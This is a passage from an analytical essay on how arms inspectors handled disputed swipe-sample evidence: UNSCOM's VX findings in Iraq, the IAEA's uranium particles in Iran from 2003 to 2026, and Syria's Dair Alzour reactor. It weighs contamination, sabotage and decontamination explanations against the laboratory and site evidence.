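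On 22 and 23 October, 21 experts from seven countries, including China, France and Russia, met in New York with UNSCOM's specialists. They unanimously judged all the laboratories' data, including the negative results, "conclusive and valid". They concluded that the VX products contradicted Iraq's declaration, and that the traces of decontaminant did not fit its claim that the containers had held only alcohols. But they had no obvious explanation for the unidentified compounds, which were common in the second round and absent from the first.

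Butler (1998) reported in *The Iraq Crisis* that by mid-December Iraq was claiming for the first time that someone had deliberately contaminated the samples taken to the United States. He replied that three international expert teams had confirmed the results, which answered a complaint about the chemistry but not a charge of tampering.

### Why the results differed

Duplicate samples can differ without any tampering, especially when they come from something that has exploded. The liquid in a warhead touches only the inside of its container. After the blast, some fragments carry residue in a crack or weld and others carry none, and a swab picks up only part of the residue.

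Suppose that one fragment in 20 carries a trace that any competent laboratory would detect. A laboratory that tests 40 fragments has a 13% chance of finding nothing. If two laboratories each test their own 40, there is a 22% chance that only one will find a trace. When traces are very faint, laboratories disagree even about portions of one well-mixed sample. If each has an even chance of detecting the trace, they will disagree half the time.

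This is enough to explain the difference between the French and Swiss results. Both laboratories worked on samples from the same 40 fragments, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war. One laboratory could find a possible trace in one of its 40 samples, and the other find none, without either making a mistake.

Chance is unlikely to explain why the American laboratory found 11 positives in 46 fragments and then none in 43. If the 11 positives had been distributed at random among all 89 fragments, the probability of all of them falling in the first group would have been about 1 in 2,700. Different detection limits are also an unlikely cause, since the same laboratory did both sets of tests, although the experts' report does not give the limits.

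The choice of fragments may explain part of the gap. The first round covered all 45 warheads, while the second covered only the 20 that Iraq said had held alcohols. Most of the 11 positives may have come from the other 25, which the second round did not test. The experts' summary does not give the number from each group.

Decontamination would explain why the later fragments carried chemicals that the earlier ones lacked. Reuters read the October report as a hint that Iraq had cleaned the fragments between the two rounds. Iraq had a motive, since Butler gave it the first results during his visit to Baghdad in mid-June. But most of the fragments that went to France and Switzerland were ones UNSCOM had not sampled before, so Iraq would have had to clean many pieces or guess which ones the inspectors would choose. A decontaminant breaks VX down, and the American laboratory had detected products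 of that breakdown, so Iraq would have had to wash those off as well.

The French experts suggested that Iraq might have used the decontaminant to destroy biological agents. UNSCOM objected that Iraq had declared using only potassium permanganate for that purpose, sometimes with formaldehyde. It also pointed out that the fragments came from the burial site for chemical warheads. If the French experts were right, UNSCOM's count of the biological warheads was in doubt. The suggestion also does not explain why the first samples had no trace of the decontaminant.

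Decay is a less convincing explanation. The traces had survived seven years in the ground before the first round, so two or three more months would probably not have removed them all, even if digging had exposed the metal to sun and air.

The first samples could also have been contaminated by accident. The American laboratory reviewed its work and found no sign of this, but a laboratory's review of itself is weak evidence in a dispute about its honesty. The laboratory had previously handled samples from the VX dump, and the chemicals on the warheads resembled those from the dump. Iraq loading its own VX into the warheads would explain the resemblance, but so would residue from the dump reaching the warhead samples, either in the laboratory or on the inspectors' equipment.

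### A problem of sampling more than of chemistry

In September, reporters asked the Pentagon about claims that the Swiss and French laboratories had "failed to confirm" the American finding, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998). The phrase is misleading because neither laboratory had tested the samples in which the Americans found VX. The American laboratory didn't find VX in its second set of samples either. In that round, all three laboratories detected the same decontamination products and unidentified compounds, which is good evidence that they could detect the same substances in similar material.

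The main disagreement was therefore between two rounds of sampling. The second round could not confirm or refute the first. The VX finding from the first round still rested on one laboratory's work, so it would not have counted under the OPCW's two-laboratory rule.

UNSCOM could have learned much more from true split samples, by sending portions of the extracts from the 11 positive samples to the French and Swiss laboratories with blind controls. A clear negative from those laboratories would have pointed to contamination at Aberdeen. To answer the charge of tampering, UNSCOM also needed an intact custody record from the excavation onwards, a jointly sealed portion left with Iraq, and unused swabs that had travelled with the real ones.

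The fragments' earlier history was harder to establish. The October experts recommended asking Iraq to explain the fragments' "origin and history", which suggests that UNSCOM could not reconstruct it alone. Iraq had destroyed and buried the warheads by itself, so inspectors depended on the state under investigation for the record of those years. Delay made the problem worse. Inspectors first verified the fragments in 1992 but did not sample them thoroughly until 1998, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005).

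UNMOVIC changed the rules in response. At least two outside laboratories would analyse each sample, Iraq would receive one portion, and UNMOVIC would keep another for reference. UNMOVIC would own the laboratories' raw data and take responsibility for the conclusions. It also warned against relying on negative results. In 1991 a laboratory had found no biological agents in samples from the Al Hakam plant, where Iraq later admitted producing them.

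### What later inquiries found

Iraq maintained its account in *A Factual Report about the Implementation of Iraq's Obligations* (2002), which rejects the American result on the ground that Iraq never made VX stable enough for use in munitions. UNMOVIC had reason to doubt this. Iraq said it had used only a few grams of stabiliser, but inspectors had found the chemical spread widely and deeply at the dump, which implied far more. In March 2003 UNMOVIC still listed VX among the unresolved questions and wanted Iraq to explain the nerve agent product on one of the warhead swipes.

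The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the United States after the 2003 invasion, found no stockpile of VX. But it concluded in 2004 that Iraq had weaponised VX in 1988 and dropped three VX bombs on Iran, according to a passage from its report in the Washington Examiner. Iraq had declared those bombs as part of a storage trial, and its claim never to have used VX as a weapon was therefore false. That makes the warhead finding more believable but does not confirm it, since filling three aircraft bombs is different from loading VX into long-range missiles. UNMOVIC's final compendium, from 2007, still records the VX products on the warhead remnants. It also lists as unaccounted for 1.5 tonnes of VX that Iraq said it had poured on the ground.

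### The damage to UNSCOM

The finding strengthened UNSCOM at first. A British minister said that all five permanent members of the Security Council had accepted it, and that the Russian delegate had no doubt about the tests. Goshko's sources said that Russian diplomats reacted more coolly and implied that the United States had leaked the report to discredit Iraq. Russia, France and China wanted to end sanctions, and the second round gave them a reason to question a finding that made this harder.

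Butler made the problem worse by declaring that no other laboratory could change the result, because he could then hardly present the French and Swiss tests as a real check. When he sent the experts' report to the Security Council in October, he highlighted the words "conclusive and valid" and the contradictions in Iraq's account, but in his summary he left out the difference that the experts could not explain.

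The VX dispute helped to keep the question of Iraq's disarmament open, though it did not end the inspections by itself. Iraq suspended cooperation on 5 August, after its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, demanded that Butler certify Iraq as disarmed and Butler refused. By then UNSCOM had accounted for at least 43 of the 45 warheads, but the United Nations' *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998) explains that UNSCOM could not judge whether this accounting was sufficient until it had resolved the VX question. UNSCOM's inspectors left in December, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and never returned.

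Press reports in January 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq probably hurt UNSCOM's reputation more than the laboratory results did. They also made the results harder to defend, because an inspectorate suspected of spying has trouble defending evidence that only an American laboratory has confirmed. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Russian officials later hinted that inspectors had fabricated evidence using a tiny reference sample of VX from their Baghdad laboratory. Laboratories need such samples to check their instruments, so having one is not evidence of fraud. The UN nevertheless asked the OPCW to recruit a new team of scientists to close the laboratory.

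## Iran's explanations for uranium particles, 2003 to 2026

Unlike Iraq, which dismissed the VX finding as a fabrication by American scientists, Iran has mostly accepted what laboratories found in the IAEA's swipe samples but has disputed how the particles got there. Since 2003 it has blamed imported centrifuge parts, a foreign mining operation, scrap metal, an unsteady enrichment process and saboteurs. The IAEA accepted some of these explanations, at least provisionally, and rejected others. Its decisions depended largely on whether inspectors could compare the particles with uranium from the source Iran named.

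### Second-hand centrifuge parts

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran told the IAEA that it had developed the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, without foreign help and had not yet enriched any uranium. In the first half of 2003 inspectors took swipe samples at Natanz's pilot plant before Iran had fed any uranium into it. Laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium in the samples.

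Inspectors also wanted to take swipe samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had worked on centrifuges. Iran refused until August, and by then it had renovated the building. The swipes still picked up low-enriched and highly enriched uranium particles. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas, but said it had enriched the uranium to only 1.2%.

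Iran blamed the highly enriched particles on second-hand centrifuge parts it had bought abroad through middlemen. This contradicted its claim to have built the centrifuges alone. An invented excuse would probably have revealed less, although Iran had few other explanations available.

Inspectors could test the claim by comparing imported parts with parts made in Iran. If all the contamination came from the imported parts, the Iranian-made parts should carry the same kinds of particles, only fewer of them. But the IAEA reported in 2004 that imported parts carried both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, while Iranian-made parts carried mostly low-enriched uranium. It also reported that the contamination at Kalaye differed from that at Natanz, although Iran gave the same source for both. One room at Kalaye had many particles enriched to 36%, while the imported parts had hardly any.

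A better test needed uranium from the supplier. In early 2004 the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad, and in 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA some of its own centrifuge parts to swipe for uranium dust. If Iran's parts had once run in a Pakistani plant, similar parts still in Pakistan should carry dust with similar mixes of isotopes. Pakistan chose which parts to hand over, so a mismatch would have been weak evidence. A match was stronger evidence because Pakistan had no obvious reason to fake dust that helped Iran and confirmed Khan's sales.

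In September 2005 the IAEA reported that the comparison tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of most of the highly enriched particles. The agency could not reach a firm conclusion about the other particles, particularly the low-enriched ones. Those were harder to attribute because Iran had also produced low-enriched uranium, so they could have come from either country.

The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* says that Iran and the IAEA agreed in August 2007 on a plan to resolve the remaining questions. In early 2008, the IAEA accepted a similar explanation for particles on vacuum equipment from a Tehran university. Iran said someone had tested used centrifuge parts with the equipment, and the IAEA found nothing in its data to contradict this.

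The Board of Governors first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, the same month that a report largely supported Iran's explanation that the particles came from imported parts. The Board did so because Iran had hidden nuclear work and material for years, including the tests at Kalaye, and the origin of the particles did not explain that concealment.

### Turquzabad, Varamin and "Marivan"

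The second dispute began after Israel stole an archive on Iran's past weapons work in 2018 and shared it with the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. The IAEA then asked about four places that Iran had never declared. Inspectors saw no point in taking swipe samples at one of them, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, because Iran had razed it in 2003 and 2004.

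Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly identified the storage yard at Turquzabad, in Tehran, in September 2018. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues (2018), in *Revealed*, counted 15 shipping containers there in satellite images taken before the announcement. The yard had looked the same from February 2017 until mid-2018. From November 2018, the IAEA saw signs in satellite images that someone was scraping the ground. Inspectors took swipe samples there on 22 February 2019.

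Iran refused access to the other two sites in January 2020 and agreed to allow it that August. One was at Varamin. The other, near Abadeh, is the site the IAEA calls "Marivan".

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025), a comprehensive report that the Board had requested, sets out the results from all three sites:

| Site | Use, according to the IAEA | Uranium particles | Iran's explanations | IAEA's judgement |
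|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Storage of nuclear material or contaminated equipment until 2018 | Natural, slightly depleted and low-enriched, some up to 18% | Scrap from declared sites; sabotage | Scrap not credible; sabotage unsupported |
| Varamin | Pilot plant for processing uranium, 1999–2003 | Processed natural uranium | Sodium sulphate production; sabotage | Neither supported by the evidence |
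| "Marivan" | Explosive tests in 2003 | Depleted uranium | Earlier foreign mining and laboratory work | Possible |

At first Iran played down the particles from Turquzabad, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2019). It then said that the yard dealt in scrap and might have received equipment from declared nuclear sites. It suggested that the particles might have come from a machine once used at the uranium conversion plant in Isfahan and later sold by a uranium plant near Bandar Abbas. Inspectors visited these places to check. The particles at Turquzabad lacked impurities that were common at Bandar Abbas, which counted against Iran's explanation.

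The scrap explanation also did not account for the enriched and depleted particles. Iran might have done better to blame imported centrifuge parts again, since the Pakistani equipment had carried several kinds of enriched uranium. But Iran would then have had to admit storing centrifuge equipment at Turquzabad, where it says there has never been any nuclear activity or storage. The IAEA says it has no assessment of where the low-enriched particles came from. The agency could look for similar particles in its data from 2005.

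Iran and the IAEA also disagree about where the containers went. Iran says workers cut them all up and sent the metal to a smelter, and in April 2025 it showed the IAEA a video of how quickly they could do this. The IAEA thinks some left the yard intact in 2018. If the agency is right, nuclear material or equipment may still be in storage elsewhere.

Iran says the Varamin site extracted sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until 2004, when the business stopped making economic sense. The IAEA found no support for this in its samples or in satellite images. In *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), its 3 June reply to the IAEA's report, Iran objects that the failure to find the salt does not prove it was never there. This is reasonable, because sodium sulphate dissolves easily in water and the site had been exposed to the weather for 16 years. But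 a salt works would not leave processed uranium behind, so Iran would still need to explain the particles even if its account of the site were true.

Iran had more success explaining the depleted uranium particles at "Marivan". It said that another country had run a mine and a chemical laboratory there in the 1960s and 1970s. Mining alone would not produce depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment, but a laboratory might have had some in its chemicals or as shielding against radiation. In May 2023 the IAEA called this a possible explanation and said that the matter was "no longer outstanding at that stage". Iran describes the file as closed, but the IAEA says that it never considered the matter resolved and still believes that Iran tested implosion systems for a nuclear weapon at the site.

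The IAEA has reasons for that belief besides the particles. Iran said a bunker at the site had sheltered staff who were disposing of old munitions, but the IAEA replied that workers at a large outdoor range don't need a bunker because they can keep their distance. Demolition of nearby buildings began in July 2019, immediately after the IAEA gave Iran the results from Turquzabad. Iran blames the demolition on scavengers looking for scrap iron. That could be true, though the timing makes deliberate concealment more likely.

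### The match with sealed uranium

The most important new evidence in the IAEA's report came from a declared site. Between 1995 and 2000 Iran secretly made uranium metal at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. It declared the work in 2003, and the IAEA put the leftover metal and waste under seal. In March 2022 Iran moved material that it said contained 302.7 kilograms of natural uranium to the conversion plant at Isfahan and dissolved it while inspectors monitored.

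Nearly all the metal came from uranium tetrafluoride that Iran had imported from a single foreign source. The exporter's documents recorded a small amount of uranium-236, a sign of past reactor use, and the IAEA confirmed this by measurement. The uranium-236 and the proportion of uranium-234 together gave the material a recognisable signature.

The IAEA used the signature to check how much uranium the waste had contained. The solution at Isfahan had less uranium-236 than it should have, so other uranium must have diluted it. Iran said the tank had held leftovers from earlier work. In an example with invented figures, the tank holds 320 kilograms of uranium, and the proportion of uranium-236 is 90% of that in the imported material. If the leftovers contained no uranium-236, 288 kilograms came from Jaber Ibn Hayan and 32 kilograms were already in the tank. The shipment would be 14.7 kilograms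 short of Iran's figure.

The real shipment was also short, by more than measurement errors could explain. Iran replies that nothing can be missing, because the material had been under IAEA seal since 2003. The seals are good evidence that nobody removed uranium after that date. But the IAEA could not measure the waste accurately when it applied them, so it relied on Iran's declaration for the amount inside, which the seals cannot verify.

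Iran submitted corrected accounts for the Isfahan plant in February 2024. The IAEA accepted them, but they implied that uranium was missing from the earlier experiments. In October 2024, according to the IAEA's February 2025 report, Iran called the agency's results "not correct" and demanded a revision of the accounts.

The IAEA also compared swipes from Isfahan in 2022 with those from Turquzabad and found natural uranium particles with the Jaber Ibn Hayan signature in both sets. If the match is correct, uranium from the secret metal experiments, or equipment contaminated with it, probably reached the storage yard.

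The match is stronger evidence if it is based on more particles. If one atom in a million in a one-micrometre particle were uranium-236, an instrument that counted 1% of the atoms would record about 130 uranium-236 atoms, with a random error of 9%. If one uranium-235 atom in 10,000 were bonded to hydrogen, the false uranium-236 signal would be nearly three quarters as large as the real one. One matching particle would therefore be weak evidence, but several dozen that agreed would be hard to dismiss. The IAEA's report gives neither the number of matching particles nor the margin of error.

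Iran calls the match "an unprecedented statement" and says it received no information about it. The IAEA says it told Iran, but accepts that it did so recently and that Iran might need more time to reply. The Board voted 12 days after the report. On either account, Iran had little time to examine a technical result that was very important to the case.

### The sabotage claim

After failing to find any other cause, Iran suggested in March 2022 that someone had planted the particles at Turquzabad. On 28 May 2025, three days before the IAEA issued its report, Iranian officials presented the results of an intelligence investigation. They said a secret network of Iranians, some with dual nationality, had worked with citizens of at least three named countries to discredit Iran. As evidence they offered official documents in Persian, Western media reports and printouts of two emails.

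The IAEA replied that this was not enough to change its assessment. In its letter of 3 June, Iran insisted that there were "substantive traces of sabotage" and offered further information about the network. Iran Daily's *Israel behind 'sabotage, contamination' in disputed sites* reports that Iran's atomic energy organisation blamed Israel. Iran International, a news outlet, reports that Iran might supply more documents "at an appropriate time".

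Israel had a motive to plant uranium in Iran, and the theft of the archive showed that its agents could get into a secret store there. If Israel had both supplied the documents that pointed to a site and planted uranium at it, the agreement between the documents and the swipe samples would not support the IAEA's case. Iran argues more broadly that the whole case rests on fabrications by an enemy.

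But not all of the evidence came from Israel. Inspectors matched photographs of the sites to the ground, which shows that the photographs were of the right places but doesn't prove what happened there. The IAEA itself measured the uranium from Jaber Ibn Hayan. Planted dust at Turquzabad could not have caused the shortage in sealed waste, because that shortage goes back to a figure Iran supplied in 2003. The shortage shows that Iran's earlier accounts were unreliable, though it doesn't show where the missing uranium went.

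Anyone who planted the matching particles would also have needed uranium with the right signature. The foreign supplier may have had more of it, or an insider could have collected dust at Jaber Ibn Hayan before 2003, but either route would have been much harder than scattering ordinary uranium. The planter would also have needed slightly depleted particles and particles enriched to various levels, whose origin even the IAEA cannot explain. Old equipment from several places could easily leave such a mixture.

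The timing makes planting even harder. Before Netanyahu's speech in September 2018, a saboteur would have had to contaminate a yard full of containers and hope that enough uranium remained after the Iranians removed the containers and scraped the ground. After the speech, the saboteur would have had to enter a place that Iran had strong reason to guard. Neither is impossible, but storage of contaminated equipment is a simpler explanation.

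Security camera footage might have settled part of the argument. In February 2019, inspectors noticed an unusual number of cameras on a warehouse, and they later asked for evidence of the alleged sabotage. Iran said it had installed the cameras only after Netanyahu's speech. The IAEA says photographs, including some from Iranian media, show the cameras there earlier. Iran replies that no such photographs exist in its media and that the IAEA never showed it any. The IAEA could resolve this point by publishing a dated photograph, but the recordings from before the speech may no longer exist.

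Iran has also accused an inspector of sabotage. In 2019 its nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said guards had caught a visiting inspector with "suspicious" material at a nuclear facility, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2019). That happened about eight months after the sampling at Turquzabad, so it cannot explain the particles there. Accidental contamination from an inspector is a more realistic worry, because inspectors had often visited Jaber Ibn Hayan. The IAEA swipes inspectors' clothes and gear to detect this, and could strengthen its case by telling Iran what those swipes showed.

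### Evidence that could test for planting

The position of the particles would be one of the better clues to whether someone planted them. The IAEA says the heavy, widespread contamination at Turquzabad points to nuclear material having been there, but someone could scatter dust widely. Particles sealed under an old floor would be more convincing evidence that material had been there. At Varamin, where the IAEA says Iran demolished most buildings in 2004, inspectors could dig beneath undisturbed rubble. Uranium there would almost certainly date from before the demolition, long before anyone had a reason to fake a result for inspectors. Finding particles only in the top layer of dust would strengthen the case for planting.

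Dating the uranium particles could help at Varamin because the IAEA says that work there ended in 2003. Uranium purified in 2012 could not have come from the alleged plant, though an earlier date would not rule out sabotage with old material. But natural uranium particles contain so little thorium-230 that an instrument that counts 1% of the thorium-230 atoms would need about 250 one-micrometre particles from the same batch to date 20-year-old uranium to within about two years.

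Impurities in the uranium offer another test. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, illustrates how nuclear forensics can compare uranium ore concentrates by their lead and strontium isotopes (SIPRI 2018). The IAEA believes Varamin processed ore from the Gchine mine near Bandar Abbas. If inspectors recovered enough material at Varamin and it matched Gchine ore, a saboteur would have needed uranium from that mine. A single particle usually provides too little material for this method.

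Iran has invited the IAEA to visit the smelter that it says received the containers. The IAEA is willing to go but says that a visit would not explain the particles or locate what the containers had held. A visit could still be useful because melting contaminated steel leaves most of the uranium in the slag, the waste that floats on top. Slag from 2018 with the Jaber Ibn Hayan signature would suggest that the containers had carried the uranium before they reached the smelter. Clean slag would be much weaker evidence against this, since the smelter might have mixed in scrap from many sources or thrown the relevant batch away.

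If Iran wants others to believe the sabotage claim, it needs to supply the original emails with server records, not just printouts, so that outside experts can check who sent them and when. Investigators would also need to know who entered each site, on what date, and where the uranium came from. A confession from a detained suspect would be poor evidence unless it included details that investigators could verify, such as a hidden supply of uranium with the same unusual isotopes as the particles.

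### Particles enriched to 83.7% at Fordow

Iran was in a stronger position when inspectors found unexpected particles at a declared plant. In January 2023, on an unannounced visit to the underground enrichment plant at Fordow, inspectors noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the IAEA. Swipes taken where the enriched gas leaves the machines then showed particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, above Iran's declared maximum of 60%.

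Iran did not dispute the measurement. It said the enrichment level had fluctuated unintentionally, either when production of uranium enriched to 60% began in November 2022 or when staff changed a feed cylinder. This explanation is physically plausible. If less gas flows out of a connected group of centrifuges, the gas near the outlet can stay in the machines longer and become more enriched than the operator planned.

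The IAEA could test the explanation against the plant's operating records and its own measurements of the product. If Iran had deliberately produced uranium enriched to 84%, some should have been collected in a container, but the agency saw no sign that Iran had accumulated any. In May 2023 it reported that Iran's information was not inconsistent with the explanation and that it had no further questions, but it did not confirm the explanation. A short deliberate trial might have left similar traces if Iran had then mixed the product back into less enriched gas. The particles therefore show that the machines reached this enrichment level, at least briefly, but not whether the operators intended it.

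### The Board's finding and the file since then

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. In its resolution, the Board criticised Iran for "repeatedly failing" to give technically credible explanations for the particles, and for cleaning up sites. The Board based the finding on Iran's lack of cooperation, which meant rejecting Iran's claim to have cooperated as much as the rules required. It did not have to prove where each particle came from.

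Iran argues that the Board closed these questions in 2015, when it ended its investigation of past weapons work. The Arms Control Association replies that the later investigation concerns Iran's separate duty to account for all its nuclear material. The IAEA's position is stronger on this point, because missing uranium still matters after an agreement to stop investigating old weapons research. Iran has a stronger argument in noting that the IAEA found no credible sign of a structured, undeclared nuclear programme operating in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the IAEA linked Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and "Marivan" to a programme that ended in the early 2000s.

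Analysts who agreed about Iran's past breaches proposed different remedies. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) called for the Board to refer the case to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* urged a negotiated deal to bring Iran back into compliance. The Board put off a referral. In a resolution adopted the day before Israel attacked Iran, it told Iran to explain the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad, give the current location of the material or equipment, and allow further sampling.

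In June 2026 the IAEA reported that Iran had again not engaged with it on these questions. The Board referred the case to the Security Council that September. On 13 November the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran would not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats. Six days later Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, said holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The military threats help account for the deadlock over bombed plants, but Iran had more than five years before the first attack to explain the particles from Turquzabad.

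New samples from the disputed sites are unlikely for now. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the agreement that let inspectors visit undeclared places, and the bombing damaged the Isfahan plant where it had dissolved the Jaber Ibn Hayan uranium. The IAEA can still re-examine any swipes it kept from Turquzabad and Isfahan. It could send coded portions to laboratories in several countries, including Russia and China, and give Iran the full measurements. This would test the match between the two places without new access, but it could not show who brought the uranium to Turquzabad.

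## Syria's claim that missiles left the uranium at Dair Alzour

Like Iran, Syria accepted that a site it had never declared held traces of processed uranium, and mainly disputed how they got there. It said they came from the missiles that had destroyed the building on the site. The dispute remained unsettled for years, partly because Syria had removed the wreckage. Then its government fell, and in 2026 the new government led inspectors to tonnes of hidden reactor fuel.

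### Samples from a levelled site

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a large, box-shaped building in eastern Syria, at a site that the IAEA calls Dair Alzour and others call Al Kibar. In April 2008 the United States said that Syria had been building a nuclear reactor there with North Korean help but had not yet put any nuclear material into it. The alleged reactor was gas-cooled and graphite-moderated, like the one at Yongbyon, a type that runs on natural uranium and is well suited to making plutonium. Syria said it was a military building connected with missiles.

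The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008), the first of many reports with that title, shows that the inspectors had little evidence to examine. The earliest commercial satellite images of the bombed site that the agency could obtain were taken on 24 October 2007, after Syria had cleared and levelled it. When inspectors arrived on 23 June 2008, Syria let them enter all the remaining buildings and take environmental samples, but gave them no documents about the destroyed building and no access to the debris.

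Several laboratories in the IAEA's network found a "significant number" of particles of anthropogenic, or chemically processed, natural uranium in the samples. The IAEA pointed out in February 2010 that Syria had no reported stock of natural uranium. The samples also contained graphite and stainless steel, but these were weaker evidence because the graphite particles were too small to be tested for the purity a reactor needs, and the types of steel had other uses.

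### The missile explanation

Syria replied on 11 November 2008 that the "only explanation" for the uranium particles was uranium in the Israeli missiles. It found the small number of particles strange, and pointed out that one sample had three while four others, taken within 30 metres, had none. According to the IAEA's August 2009 report, Syria added that month that a building still under construction could not have been the source.

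All three particles came from one of the five samples, but this uneven pattern does little to support Syria's claim. If the particles had landed independently, the chance of all three ending up in the same sample would have been one in 25. They probably arrived together, perhaps as one speck that broke up. A missile containing uranium would be expected to spread dust widely around the building, so the four samples without particles are at least as hard to reconcile with Syria's explanation as with the IAEA's. The clearing of the site makes any pattern hard to interpret, though, because bulldozers move and bury soil.

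The argument about the unfinished building is better, because a reactor that has never held fuel does not produce uranium dust. But dust can still reach the site on fuel delivered before loading, or on workers or equipment from a fuel plant.

In February 2009 the IAEA said there was a low probability that missiles had brought the uranium to Dair Alzour. It said the particles' isotopic composition, chemical composition and form were all inconsistent with uranium munitions. The particles were natural uranium, whereas weapons makers who want uranium for its density normally use depleted uranium, which is cheap. The particles' form can also help identify their source, because uranium munitions tend to burn on impact and leave different particles from those of a chemical plant. The IAEA did not publish the measurements behind its judgement, so outside experts could not check it.

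The IAEA later considered whether the aircraft could have scattered the particles in some other way. In September 2010 it called this improbable too, partly because of how the particles were distributed among the sampling points. In its May 2011 report, the agency cited only the particles' form and distribution as evidence against both possibilities, and did not explain why it no longer mentioned isotopes.

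Israel could have helped test Syria's claim by saying what its munitions contained. In December 2008 it told the IAEA only that it "could not have been the source" of the uranium, and it did not answer a request for details the following May. Its denial is weak evidence because Israel dropped the bombs and gave nothing to support what it said.

Syria had access to better evidence but disposed of it. If the missiles contained uranium, their fragments would have proved it. The IAEA asked in November 2008 to sample the debris and later asked for the remains of the munitions as well. Syria said that it had already disposed of the debris and that the request had come more than a year after the attack. The request did come that late, but Syria had buried the wreckage within seven weeks of the attack. Syria never gave the IAEA any test results of its own to support the missile explanation.

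### Similar particles in Damascus

Routine samples taken in August 2008 at a second site, a small research reactor in Damascus, also contained anthropogenic natural uranium. The particles were in and around the reactor's hot cells. The IAEA said in June 2009 that it needed to examine a possible connection with Dair Alzour.

Syria first attributed these particles to reference materials that the laboratory used for chemical analysis, or to a shielded transport container. Inspectors sampled both, and the IAEA reported in November 2009 that neither carried such particles, although other equipment did. Syria then admitted that staff had made tens of grams of a uranium compound in unreported experiments, using yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore. The yellowcake came from a pilot plant at Homs that purified phosphoric acid.

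Inspectors sampled specific batches at Homs on 1 April 2011. The results fitted Syria's account, and the IAEA returned the matter to routine inspection. The Damascus particles therefore did not support the case about Dair Alzour. They do show the value of access, because when inspectors could sample the source that Syria named, they disproved one explanation and found support for another within about two years.

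### "Very likely" a reactor

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (May 2011) relies more heavily on the building and its water supply than on the samples. The building's dimensions matched those of the Yongbyon reactor. Images that two member states had taken soon after the bombing appeared to show a cylindrical radiation shield, rooms for heat exchangers and a pond for used fuel. A radar image that the IAEA obtained itself was consistent with those images, as far as its resolution allowed.

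Syria had more difficulty explaining the water pipes. Inspectors had seen river pumps large enough to cool a 25-megawatt (thermal) reactor. Syria said the pumps served a civilian water treatment plant five kilometres away, but satellite images showed that it connected them to that plant only after the bombing. It also removed sections of the pipe that would have carried water from the building back to the river.

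The IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It wrote that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is impossible and that it has to draw reasonable inferences. It was more cautious about the particles, saying that they indicated "a connection to nuclear related activities" but that it had not been able to determine where they came from.

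On 9 June 2011 the IAEA's Board of Governors voted to find Syria in non-compliance and to report it to the Security Council. The Board based its finding on Syria's undeclared construction of a reactor and its failure to supply the reactor's design. The uranium particles appear only in the resolution's preamble, among the reasons for concern about international peace and security. The Board therefore reached its finding without having to decide how the uranium had arrived, as it would with Iran in 2025.

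### What Syria had hidden

Since May 2008, the IAEA had wanted to visit three other places because of their suspected links to the bombed building. Bashar al-Assad's government let inspectors take samples at all three before it fell in December 2024. The IAEA reported in September 2025 that samples from one of them contained many particles of anthropogenic natural uranium. Some particles were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. The new government said it had no information that could explain the particles.

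Two later articles, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026), mistakenly place the 2024 samples at the bombed site, though the IAEA's own report does not. New particles from the bombed site would have been a repeat of the 2008 test. Particles from somewhere else show that Syria processed uranium at that other location, but they do not confirm the 2008 result.

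The decisive evidence came from another undeclared site, which inspectors had not known to ask about. The new government told the IAEA about it on 17 July 2026, under a secret deal that the United States had brokered, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). American officials said the material there was yellowcake. Grossi told reporters in Liechtenstein that he and his inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach it when they went in August (*Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, of which some 55 tonnes was in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste.

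In a confidential report on 1 September, the IAEA confirmed that the bombed building was a reactor under construction and that Syria had made the fuel itself, according to Murphy (2026), *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that one of the three related sites was for uranium conversion or making fuel. The other two stored construction materials, and one of them was also meant for reprocessing used fuel.

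According to Zappei (2026), *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, excavation of the bombed site had exposed cooling equipment "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor". Grossi said the reactor had been almost complete, and he thought it very possible that Assad's government had set off its own explosions at the site to hinder an investigation (Zappei and Colborne (2026), *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

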